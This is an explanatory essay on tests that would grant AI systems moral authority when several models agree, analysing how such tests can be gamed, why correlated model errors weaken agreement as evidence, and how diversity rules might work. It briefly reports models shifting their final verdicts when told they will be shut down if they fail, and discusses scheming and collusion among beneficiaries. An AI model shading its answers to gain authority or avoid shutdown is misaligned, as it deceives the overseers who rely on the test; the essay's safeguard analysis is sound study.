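# Safeguards for tests that would give AI systems moral authority when they agree

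## What is an agreement test for AI moral authority, and who gains when it is passed?

An agreement test, sometimes called a convergence gate, is a rule that would let an AI system take over moral decisions once it and other AI systems reach the same conclusions after reflection. An AI that passes gains moral authority, meaning that people and institutions act on its moral judgments without a human approving each one. The idea is part of a wider debate about "handoff", the transfer of important decisions from people to AIs. The test is appealing because ethics has no answer key, so an examiner cannot mark a model's moral views like arithmetic but can check whether separately built models agree.

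As far as the public record shows, no developer, regulator or government makes AI moral authority depend on an agreement test. There are a few proposals, mostly from 2026, and some research that measures moral agreement among models without giving the models any authority based on the result. Much of what follows about how a test could go wrong therefore comes from fields with longer experience of tests that people want to pass, such as auditing and statistics.

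### The proposal

The most concrete version comes from *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a June 2026 essay by Bentham's Bulldog. This is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics and was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that weigh moral arguments and revise their values in response.

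The agreement idea appears late in the essay, in a passage on power grabs. If AIs are going to steer the future, companies and governments will be tempted to build AIs that promote their own narrow interests. He imagines Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each building a model that is ostensibly moral and reflective. He suggests that governments "might require the leading AI models all to reach convergence on the plan" before power changes hands, and that third-party investigators, some human and some AI, would check for collusion. He gives few other details, and does not say what counts as convergence, who appoints the investigators, or what happens if an attempt fails.

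Elsewhere in the essay, Bentham's Bulldog lists what to look for before handing over most critical decisions: strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, philosophical aptitude, willingness to keep revising their values, stable preferences, enough intelligence for the decisions in question, and a record of good low-stakes decisions (for example, in running a company). Agreement among models is not on that list. In the June essay, he presents it as an extra safeguard against any one party's values taking over, not as proof that the AIs are right.

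*Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 follow-up by Bentham's Bulldog, uses agreement to decide when to trust AIs on philosophical questions. It describes an "escalating ladder" in which human philosophers grade AIs on their philosophical skill, developers improve the AIs accordingly, the improved AIs grade the next generation, and so on. Developers could run several of these ladders with different AIs and check whether the results converge. Bentham's Bulldog expects that the models would converge if they were getting at the truth. If they converged on some subjects and split on others, one could trust their conclusions on the subjects where they converged. He would treat agreement between quite different methods the same way, including Carl Shulman's plan for AIs with different rules of reasoning.

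He admits that the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case models could become more skilled without ever converging on one answer. He thinks there is maybe a 60% chance that AIs able to get the important moral questions right can be built at all. His graders are supposed to mark the quality of the reasoning, whether or not they share the conclusion, so he would look for convergence afterwards. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that AIs can evaluate their successors as well as the ladder requires.

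In a full agreement test, governments both require models to converge (the June requirement) and treat convergence as a reason to believe the answer (the July interpretation). Models can meet the requirement without giving any reason to believe their answer. For example, three models could settle on a bargain that suits all three of their owners, which would show that no single owner had won but would show nothing about ethics. Models can also agree without bargaining because of a common cause, such as shared training text, that produces matching answers whether or not they are right. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the moral grounds that models and human annotators gave, and found that close agreement on verdicts can rest on different reasons.

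The proposals need reflective convergence, meaning agreement that parties reach after starting from different positions and considering arguments and objections. A test that records only final answers cannot distinguish five models that reached a shared view through argument from five that held it all along. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* discusses whether a society with advanced AI would converge on what is good. It rejects two grounds for optimism, present moral agreement and past moral progress. The paper is about societies rather than tests of models, but its caution against inferring future convergence from present agreement seems to apply to these tests too.

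### Mutual agreement, or agreement with a reference

The June proposal describes a mutual test, in which the leading models must agree with one another. Each developer's model is therefore both a candidate for moral authority and a check on the others. The alternative is a reference test, in which an examiner compares one candidate's answers with those of a fixed set of reference models.

The mutual test is the more natural political settlement because it gives every major developer a veto, but it is also harder to protect. If a pass gives power to all the models at once, every referee belongs to a developer that benefits from a pass, and the only reason to hold out is to get better terms. Three or four developers could easily reach an informal understanding to pass the test.

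In a reference test, the examiner can pick reference models that nobody proposes to empower, and can fix the questions and the pass mark in advance. But whoever picks the models has a great deal of influence over the result. A rival developer whose model serves as a reference might also prefer to see the candidate fail, and could tune its model to disagree with the candidate. Still, an outsider can inspect the parts of a reference test one by one, which is why the running example below uses one.

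### Trusting an AI and letting it decide

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a discussion draft from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes two things people can mean by giving power to AIs. In a trust-handoff, some set of AIs could do you grave harm if they chose to, and you rely on them not to. In a decision-handoff, AIs make the decisions, either on their own or in practice, with a human simply approving them. The draft compares a decision-handoff to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, you would study the vizier.

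Giving an AI moral authority means handing decisions over to it, which requires more than trustworthiness. The draft's other analogy is a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. The board may be sure that a candidate would never lie to it or scheme against it, and still reject him because his values or appetite for risk would take the organisation in a direction the board doesn't want. An agreement test is meant to address this second concern. It gives some evidence about what an AI would decide, but rather little about whether the AI would decide the same way once it had authority as it did in the test.

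A commenter on the draft argues that a full decision-handoff will go well only if the AIs are wise and competent on open-ended tasks that are very hard to check, are actually trying to do the desired thing on those tasks, and are not seeking power for their own ends. Matching answers to moral questions are evidence of wisdom, but hardly any evidence of effort or motive. So an agreement test could only be one of several conditions for a handoff. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* plans for deferring to AIs by testing both their capabilities and their alignment.

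The draft predicts that powerful actors will trust AI systems too early but also wait too long to let them make decisions, keeping a human in the loop long after that human mostly gets in the way. If that is right, a test so strict that no good model could pass it would also do damage, and anyone who designs safeguards has to take that into account.

### A worked example

Suppose a test uses one candidate model, five reference models and 200 moral questions, each with two possible answers. Every model considers arguments and objections on both sides before it answers. The reference answer to each question is the one that at least three of the five reference models choose. The candidate passes if it gives the reference answer to at least 180 of the 200 questions, or 90%. No proposal specifies these numbers, which are used here to make the later arguments concrete.

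A candidate that flipped a coin on every question would match about 100 times and have almost no chance of reaching 180. But the test's strictness depends on the mix of questions. If 150 of the 200 are easy, in the sense that any competent model gives the same answer (is it wrong to torture a stranger for fun?), a candidate that matches on all of those needs only 30 of the 50 hard ones, and coin-flipping gets it there about one time in ten. If 160 are easy, it needs 20 of the remaining 40, and coin-flipping succeeds about 56% of the time. A model with no moral view on the hard questions could therefore reach the 90% pass mark, even though those are the questions for which anybody would want an AI's moral authority. The scoring is also odd in that it gives a 3–2 split among the reference models the same weight as unanimous agreement.

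The numbers in this example are invented, but the uneven mix of easy and hard cases is real. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used a similar setup, giving five frontier models 100 moral scenarios with two possible answers each. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.781 when the models answered at once and 0.789 when they reasoned first, a difference well within the margin of error. Agreement differed sharply between easy and hard cases, which the overall figure doesn't show. The near-identical scores also suggest that "after reflection" may add less than it seems to, at least if reflection only means more reasoning before the model answers.

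Other researchers have used agreement rules that resemble a pass mark. To check that ambiguous items were not responsible for its results, *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) set apart the items on which at least seven of nine models gave the same initial answer, whether or not that answer matched the benchmark's label. Such a threshold is harmless in a research paper because no one has a reason to push the count from six models to seven.

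### Who gains from a pass

A beneficiary is any party that gains when a candidate passes the test. The handoff literature discusses some beneficiaries directly, while the argument for including others relies on ordinary reasoning about incentives.

The developer has the most obvious stake. Its model would hold a position that no competitor's model holds, and any slant in the model, deliberate or not, would affect decisions at a scale no lobbyist could match. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman raises the case of an AI whose advice is very favourable to the company that created it, and says that society may need to do a lot of work on its ability to verify and test such advice. Passing an agreement test would let the company answer that doubt by pointing out that other firms' models give the same advice.

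Governments gain in at least two ways. A government that controls the winning model, or has an understanding with the firm that does, can steer decisions that no longer look like its own. Stefan Torges warns in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Forethought, 2026) that unconstrained control over sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive strategic advantage. The lesser gain is political cover, since a minister could defend an unpopular decision by reporting that six AIs reflected on it and agreed. These gains matter for the design of the test because governments also set the convergence requirement in the June proposal.

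Investors would gain, because the developer's value would surely rise with its model's new standing. The handoff proposals contain little about investors, and this point comes from general experience with regulated products, where a firm's owners care a good deal about the result of an approval test.

The candidate model may also gain from passing. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that one of the more promising routes to handoff is to give AIs economic and political rights, so a pass could bring a model legal standing as well as the authority to make decisions. Whether present models have interests in any rich sense is an open question, but a model that pursues almost any goal will get further with authority than without it, and the candidate is the one answering the test questions. Limited evidence suggests that stakes affect how models answer. *Preliminary evidence for value convergence in AI models*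 reports an informal experiment of 180 trials, in some of which the experimenter told the models that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed to recommend a proposal. The reasoning stayed nearly identical, but the wording changed, especially in the final verdict, and fewer answers seemed ambiguous. This is weak evidence because the trials were few and the threat was fictional, but it is relevant because the 200-question test would score only the final verdict.

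### Goodhart's law and five ways to pass without merit

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. While nothing depends on agreement among models, it may well go along with good moral reasoning, because good reasoning is one of the things that produce agreement. Once passing a test of agreement brings large benefits, those who stand to gain look for the easiest way to produce agreement, and there are easier ways than good reasoning. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes one. Its method combines the moral scores of several models into one collective reference, weighting each model by its estimated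 reliability. It then adjusts how persistently dissenting models internally represent words for moral theories, so that those models fit the consensus better. The aim was honest research into consistency, and the method includes a check on whether the consensus captures coherent moral knowledge. But the paper describes the dissenting models as "underperforming", and a developer with a test to pass could use the technique without the check.

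In the 200-question example a beneficiary has five main ways to get a pass that means nothing, and each has a matching safeguard.

- Choose the evaluator. A developer that hires and pays the examiner can expect the benefit of the doubt on every borderline answer; the safeguard is a third-party evaluator, a body that runs or checks the test and is neither the developer nor under its control.
- Learn the questions. A developer that has seen the 200 questions can train the candidate on the expected answers, which is overfitting, success on a particular test without the quality that the test is meant to measure; the safeguard is a rotating stock of held-out questions, which the evaluator keeps from the developer and out of all training data until their use.
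- Choose similar reference models. Five close relatives of the candidate will agree with it through common cause; the safeguard is a rule that reference models must really differ, which the evaluator checks against each one's model lineage, the record of the data, base models and other models' outputs that went into it.
- Retry until lucky. A candidate with a one-in-ten chance of passing only has to keep coming back; the safeguard is a limit on attempts, where an attempt is any scored run of the candidate, or of a variant of it, whose result the developer learns.
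- Silence the objectors. People who notice that the agreement is hollow may have no standing to say so, or a good deal to lose by it; the safeguard is a dissent panel, a group whose appointed job is to make the strongest case that the agreement should not count.

Two of these safeguards draw on the handoff proposals. The June essay includes third-party investigators, and both of Bentham's Bulldog's pieces rely on models that differ from one another. Secret questions, limits on attempts and appointed dissenters come from examinations, statistics and the study of group decisions, and nobody has yet tried these three on a test of moral agreement with real authority at stake.

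## How much does agreement between AI models show?

Suppose all five reference models in the 200-question test give the same answer to one of the hard questions. You can calculate the probability that the answer is right once you specify how often each model is right and whether the models reached their answers separately. The second assumption greatly affects the result.

### Five models, one answer

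Suppose the question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely to be right before anyone asks the models. Each of the five models is right 80% of the time, and all five answer A. If A is right, the chance of five A's is 0.8⁵, or 0.32768. If B is right, all five models are wrong, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, here even, by the ratio of those chances, so the agreement favours A by 1,024 to 1.

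That calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all five got their answer from one source, perhaps an argument repeated often in their training text, and that this source is right 60% of the time.

- If A is right, five A's can come from independent work (0.9 × 0.32768 = 0.2949) or from copying (0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06), for a total of 0.3549.
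- If B is right, five A's can come from independent mistakes (0.9 × 0.00032 = 0.0003) or from copying (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04), for a total of 0.0403.
- Dividing 0.3549 by 0.0403 gives odds of about 9 to 1.

The same steps work for any chance of copying.

| Chance that all five copied | Chance of five A's if A is right | Chance of five A's if B is right | Odds for A | Probability that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
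| 0% | 0.3277 | 0.0003 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.3304 | 0.0043 | 77 to 1 | 98.7% |
| 10% | 0.3549 | 0.0403 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.4638 | 0.2002 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.6000 | 0.4000 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |

Even a 1% chance of copying cuts the odds that a unanimous answer is right by more than nine tenths. Five independent models would all make the same mistake only about three times in 10,000, so almost any other cause of a unanimous mistake is more likely. If the chance of copying is 50%, a single model picked at random would be right 70% of the time, and agreement from the other four would not make its answer more likely to be right.

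The 80% accuracy figure is also an assumption, and for hard moral questions nobody can check it. If each model were right only 40% of the time, five independent models agreeing on A would be evidence against A, by about 7.6 to 1.

### When a split vote is better evidence than a unanimous one

Extra agreement can even lower confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers a Roman pot found in Britain that might have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay errs 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. But suppose that 1% of pots come from workshops, in either country, that added the element deliberately, and that these pots test positive 90% of the time. The first few positive results make a British origin more likely. After five in a row, the probability starts to fall back towards 50%, because an ordinary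 British pot should have tested negative sooner or later. A long run of positives suggests that the pot came from one of the workshops that added the element, and the test can't show which country those pots came from.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same mathematics to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with eyewitnesses. If one line-up in a hundred is biased towards the suspect, and guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten agreeing witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They connect this with a rule in the Talmud under which the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, acquitted a defendant if its judges unanimously condemned him.

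The same happens in the five-model example. With a 10% chance of copying, three models that agree give odds of about 11 to 1 that they are right, five give 9 to 1 and ten give 4 to 1. As more models agree, the odds fall towards 1.5 to 1, the odds that the copied source alone would give. The probability that the models copied rises from 10% to 25% after five matching answers and to 51% after ten.

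On these assumptions, a 4–1 split supports the majority's answer about seven times as strongly as a unanimous vote does. Copying in this example always produces five identical answers, so a single dissenter rules it out, and the remaining evidence favours the majority by 64 to 1. I wouldn't build a scoring rule on this, since real copying might not affect every model, and a beneficiary who knew the rule could arrange for one model to dissent. But an examiner who gave extra marks for unanimity could easily be rewarding the answers most likely to have been copied.

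### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Survey statisticians have a formula for the value of a panel whose members make correlated errors. Take n judges whose errors all have the same variance, with a correlation of r between every pair. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single judge, whereas m independent judges would bring it down to 1/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

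m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent models. Adding models raises this effective number very little, because it can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. For a hundred models with the same correlation, it is still less than 1.7.

The formula describes how much the panel's average error rate would vary from one sample of questions to the next, not the probability that a unanimous answer is right. In the copying example, a 10% chance of copying gives a correlation of 0.16 between two models' errors, so under the formula the five models are equivalent to three independent ones. When three independent models with the same average accuracy, 78%, agreed, the odds that they were right would be about 45 to 1, but the true odds for the five models are 9 to 1.

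The effective number can also rise when the majority's decisions become less reliable. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten AI judges that chose the better of two responses. In one experiment they kept the judges' votes fixed and reversed up to a fifth of the reference labels, choosing cases where a group of judges with a shared bias had voted for the answer that the reversal made wrong. The majority's decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A low average correlation is therefore not very reassuring if a few of the models share a particular bias.

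### What models get wrong together

To estimate r, researchers need questions with known answers, so most of the evidence comes from outside ethics. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three datasets: 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 71 models answering 14,042, and 20 models rating 1,800 résumé-job pairs. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so for the multiple-choice questions the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the 71-model dataset, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In the 349-model dataset, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

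Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different measure. Their measure takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, and divides the difference by its largest possible value. It also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other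 developers in its band. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

The researchers also had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of that correlation reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but a clear relationship remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

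Kim and colleagues found that when a judge model's answers are treated as correct, weaker models get inflated scores because the mistakes they share with the judge are marked correct. Better models lose marks wherever they are right and the judge is wrong. If the same thing happens with moral questions, a test that treats the reference models' majority answer as correct would penalize a candidate for having better moral judgment than those models.

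Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided as much evidence as about 2.2 independent ones. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different companies. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges. An accuracy of 90.9% means odds of 10 to 1, about the same as in the copying example with five models and a 10% chance of copying.

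Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three recent frontier models from different companies. Each was right on 91–93% of 400 general comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, which is closer to moral judgment, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average model, at 71%. The 50% row of the copying table implies a correlation of 0.62, close to these figures. This suggests that the pessimistic end of the table deserves attention, but it doesn't show that half of all agreement among frontier models is copying, because other patterns of shared error could produce the same correlation with different odds.

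Several of these studies count any departure from human annotators' preferences as an error, so where people disagree, some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable answers. But Kohli found an effective number of only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Difficulty could also explain the shared errors, since everyone tends to fail on the hardest questions. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among frontier models barely changed on the general comparisons and fell only a little on the safety ones.

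Asking more questions does not make up for having too few independent models. The 200-question test collects 1,000 reference answers, and an examiner who counts each one as a separate piece of evidence could overstate the strength of the result. Hossain and colleagues tested the equivalent approach with ten judges and 100 comparisons. In up to 28% of their samples, counting every vote separately produced a statistically significant result that disappeared when they counted each comparison once. More questions give a more precise estimate of how often models agree, but they don't show why the models agree.

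### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on reasons

None of those correlations measures moral error. In ethics, researchers can measure how far models agree with one another and with people, and what reasons the models give.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* covers both verdicts and reasons. Its 500 items come from an existing ethics benchmark, with 100 each on everyday morality, duties and excuses, justice, overall welfare, and character. Three people from a pool of five annotated each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's verdict on 88–89% of the items, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

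The reasons matched less well. In one item, someone who is asked to pay cash at a toll booth replies that they don't have to, because they stole the car. People and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model chose "morally wrong", apparently in response to the theft. Across all the items on duties and excuses, annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the three frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

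In this study, the models' reasons were more like each other's than like people's. The researchers measured overlap in reasons as the number of moral principles that two respondents both cited, divided by the number that either cited. On everyday morality, the overlap was 0.42 between annotators, 0.35 between people and models, and 0.69 between frontier models. The frontier models also agreed with each other on verdicts slightly more than the annotators did, at 91% against 88%. A test that compared the models' reasons as well as their verdicts might therefore look even more reassuring, but a common cause could explain both kinds of agreement. The study is limited because its five annotators had similar Central European backgrounds and because the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict.

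*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) supports the same conclusion. When decisions involved competing values, American and Chinese models chose almost identically, while people varied widely. The models' stated values matched their choices only weakly, so models that agree on principles may not agree in action. Rewording moral cases does not necessarily reduce agreement between models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), it raised agreement slightly, apparently because outliers moved to the majority verdict.

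However, there is evidence that models from different companies weigh moral concerns differently. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models from six companies to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). The descriptions came from research on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. For example, an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about disloyalty, and models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI tended to be closer to the average American respondent than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

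This is good evidence that models differ in their moral views, but weaker evidence that they err independently, because almost every company's larger and more capable models differed more from the human average in the same direction, towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority. Kirgis calls the results preliminary, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

The two sets of findings are also compatible. A model that rates the disloyal employee 1.5 and another that rates him 3 might both answer "wrong" if the test allowed only two answers. They would disagree mainly where moral concerns conflict, as when loyalty to a friend requires unfairness to a stranger. Models with quite different priorities would therefore show high agreement on a test with few such conflicts.

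### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

What agreement between AI models could show depends on whether moral realists or anti-realists are right. Realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this and explain morality in other ways, such as an expression of attitudes or the result of a procedure for deciding what to do.

If there are moral facts, models are something like thermometers, and the Bayesian example applies unchanged. Agreement supports an answer to the extent that each model tends to track the facts and the models' errors are independent. Five thermometers from the same faulty batch will agree on the wrong temperature, and five models trained on the same text may agree on a wrong answer. A manufacturer can check a thermometer against boiling water, but moral answers have no comparable check. Even if there are moral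 facts, convergence isn't guaranteed, because some competent reasoners could fail to find some of them.

If there are no moral facts, odds of "1,024 to 1" have no independent truth to refer to, but agreement might still matter. Some anti-realists think the right answer to a moral question is whatever careful reflection would settle on, perhaps from any of a wide range of starting points. On that view, convergence after reflection is close to being the standard itself, and the models serve as samples of possible starting points. If five models start from different moral outlooks, consider the same objections and reach the same answer, that is some evidence that other starting points lead there too. Five models that took their outlook from the same text sample only one starting point.

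Other anti-realists see moral judgments as expressing what people care about. On this view, agreement among models matters if the models reflect the concerns of the people who will live with their decisions. The result of *Knowing But Not Doing* is evidence that they don't, because uniform models cannot represent a population that varies widely. If the models are uniform because a handful of companies train them in similar ways, their agreement mostly reflects those companies' choices.

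So a common cause of the models' agreement is a problem on either view. For the realist, it removes the independent evidence, and for the anti-realist, it removes the variety of starting points or of people that made agreement meaningful. Test designers therefore do not have to settle whether moral facts exist before worrying about where the models' answers came from.

### Are some shared causes good ones?

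A defender of agreement tests can reply that good reasoning is also a shared cause of agreement. Two calculators agree that 17 × 24 is 408 because both follow the rules of arithmetic, and this shared cause doesn't make the answer less reliable. Similarly, if models agree that slavery is wrong because they have all understood the same sound arguments, their agreement has a desirable common source. Requiring models to share nothing would mean including some that reason badly.

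The reply is right that a common cause does not always weaken agreement as evidence. Agreement is still evidence if the shared cause would have led the models to a different answer had that answer been right. Sound reasoning meets this condition, but a slogan repeated a million times in the training text does not.

Good reasoning explains why models agree on correct answers, but it doesn't explain their correlated errors. To measure those errors, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and Goel and colleagues subtracted the agreement that the models' accuracy would produce.

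Kohli's study also includes a small test of whether more reasoning helps. When the nine models reasoned step by step before answering, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72% to 69%. The test concerned the relations between sentences, and reflection on moral objections may work differently. The earlier comparison of moral verdicts with and without reasoning found almost no change in agreement. Still, an examiner can't assume that models agree after reflection because they reflected well.

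Telling good shared causes from bad ones is hard even when there are known answers to check against. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge. The possible explanations included an overly literal reading of the instructions, unwritten conventions, shared training, and disagreement among the human raters. The data were not enough to distinguish between them. An investigator studying moral questions would have to consider the same explanations without known answers to help.

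Suppose the five models in the Bayesian example all copy a source that is right 95% of the time instead of 60%. Their agreement then favours A by 19 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for a single independent model. But a single model copying that source would also give 19 to 1. All the confidence comes from the 95% figure, and the models' agreement gives no information about whether that figure is right.

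The reason to trust the source has to come from somewhere else, such as a direct assessment of the reasoning. The graders in Bentham's Bulldog's ladder are meant to do roughly this. If they can do it reliably, agreement between several ladders adds something only to the extent that the ladders don't share graders, training text and habits of argument.

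## How can a rule require reference models that really differ?

The simplest diversity rule would require each of the five reference models to come from a different developer. This rule is easy to check, and it stops one company from filling the panel with its own models. But separate companies can build closely related models. Most developers train on overlapping collections of web text, and many use the same contractors to hire annotators, who rate a model's answers during training. Some developers take another company's general-purpose base model and train it further. Many also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation.

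The programming model X-Coder draws on models from several developers, which a count of developers would miss. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it starts from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and learned from code that several reasoning models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, wrote in response to prompts from an OpenAI model. Rawat and colleagues think that most leading models may already have learned from each other's outputs.

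### Separate work can produce the same mistakes

Even complete separation between developers might not be enough. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. This makes software much more reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program that had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and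 compared the results with those of a heavily tested "gold" program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two cases. The shared faults that the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so taking one program from each would not have solved the problem.

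Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but fails when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. As one explanation, Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistakes.

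Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend beyond the one small program they used. They conclude only that voting may be less reliable than it would be if programs failed independently, not that it is useless. Their experiment didn't involve ethics, but hard moral questions seem at least as likely as geometry to have tempting wrong answers. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers don't rely on chance to make designs differ, but look for ways the designs could fail together and change them accordingly.

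### What a rule could specify

A diversity rule could similarly name the ways in which reference models must differ. The handoff proposals don't specify these ways, so the following list is a sketch of what a rule might contain.

| Dimension | Possible requirement | How to check it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Limited overlap, especially in text about ethics | Compare data inventories and sample the stored text | Different sources can repeat the same arguments |
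| Base model | No common ancestor | Compare the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts | Needs access to the weights |
| Developer | No common owner or major investor | Inspect company records and contracts | Separate firms can share data and teachers |
| Country | A limit on models from one country | Find out where each stage of training took place | A local firm can adapt a foreign model |
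| Value training | Different written principles, annotators and automated graders | Inspect instructions, contracts and rating records | Different contractors can follow similar instructions |
| Rules of reasoning | Different ways of weighing intuitions, evidence and theories | Read the rules and test whether the model follows them | Models can ignore their stated rules |

Value training probably deserves the closest attention, because it shapes moral answers most directly. Country of origin looks like the least useful difference to require, since the American and Chinese models discussed earlier made almost identical choices when values conflicted.

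Most of these checks rely on a developer's own records. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, point out that model cards, the descriptions that accompany a released model, are reliable only if the distributor is honest. They propose a way to test whether base models are related using only their weights. Most modern language models are built from blocks that each add a correction to the information passing through. The method multiplies a block's weight matrices together, removes a component that independently trained models also have, and compares the remainder with the matching block in another model. The average similarity is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In tests on small models, this score completely separated descendants from non-descendants, even after further training or compression. It also correctly sorted ten public models with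 the LLaMA-2 architecture into three relatives and seven unrelated models.

The method only works on models with the same number of blocks and the same internal width. It also counts a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher, even if the student imitates the teacher well, because the student learned from the teacher's outputs and inherited none of its weights. An evaluator therefore needs one test for inherited weights and another for training on a different model's outputs.

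### Weighting models by ancestry

Excluding every related model might leave too few for a panel. Climate scientists face the same problem, and some give related models less weight. In *Climate model genealogy*, Knutti and colleagues (2013) found that most climate models were closely tied to their predecessors and that some shared ideas and code with other models. This interdependence makes it harder to treat agreement among the models as independent confirmation, and they argued that it "largely goes unnoticed".

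*Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) traced the ancestry of 167 climate models from 38 institutes in 15 countries and grouped them into about a dozen families. Three families supplied about 70% of the model runs in the latest international comparison. New Zealand's model, for example, is in practice developed jointly with British ones.

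The researchers tried several weighting methods. Family weighting gives each family an equal share and divides it among the members, while code weighting divides the shares again at each branch of the family tree. When every run had equal weight, the average estimate of climate sensitivity (roughly, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) was 0.47°C higher in the latest generation of models than in the one before. Code weighting cut that gap to 0.06°C. For a set of climate feedbacks, code and family weighting both reduced the difference between generations by about 45%, while weighting by institute increased it by 37% and weighting by country by 22%.

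These results suggest that counting institutes or countries is a poor substitute for tracing the models' ancestry. But a smaller gap between generations doesn't prove that the weighted average is more accurate, and code weighting widened the gap for another quantity, the heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide.

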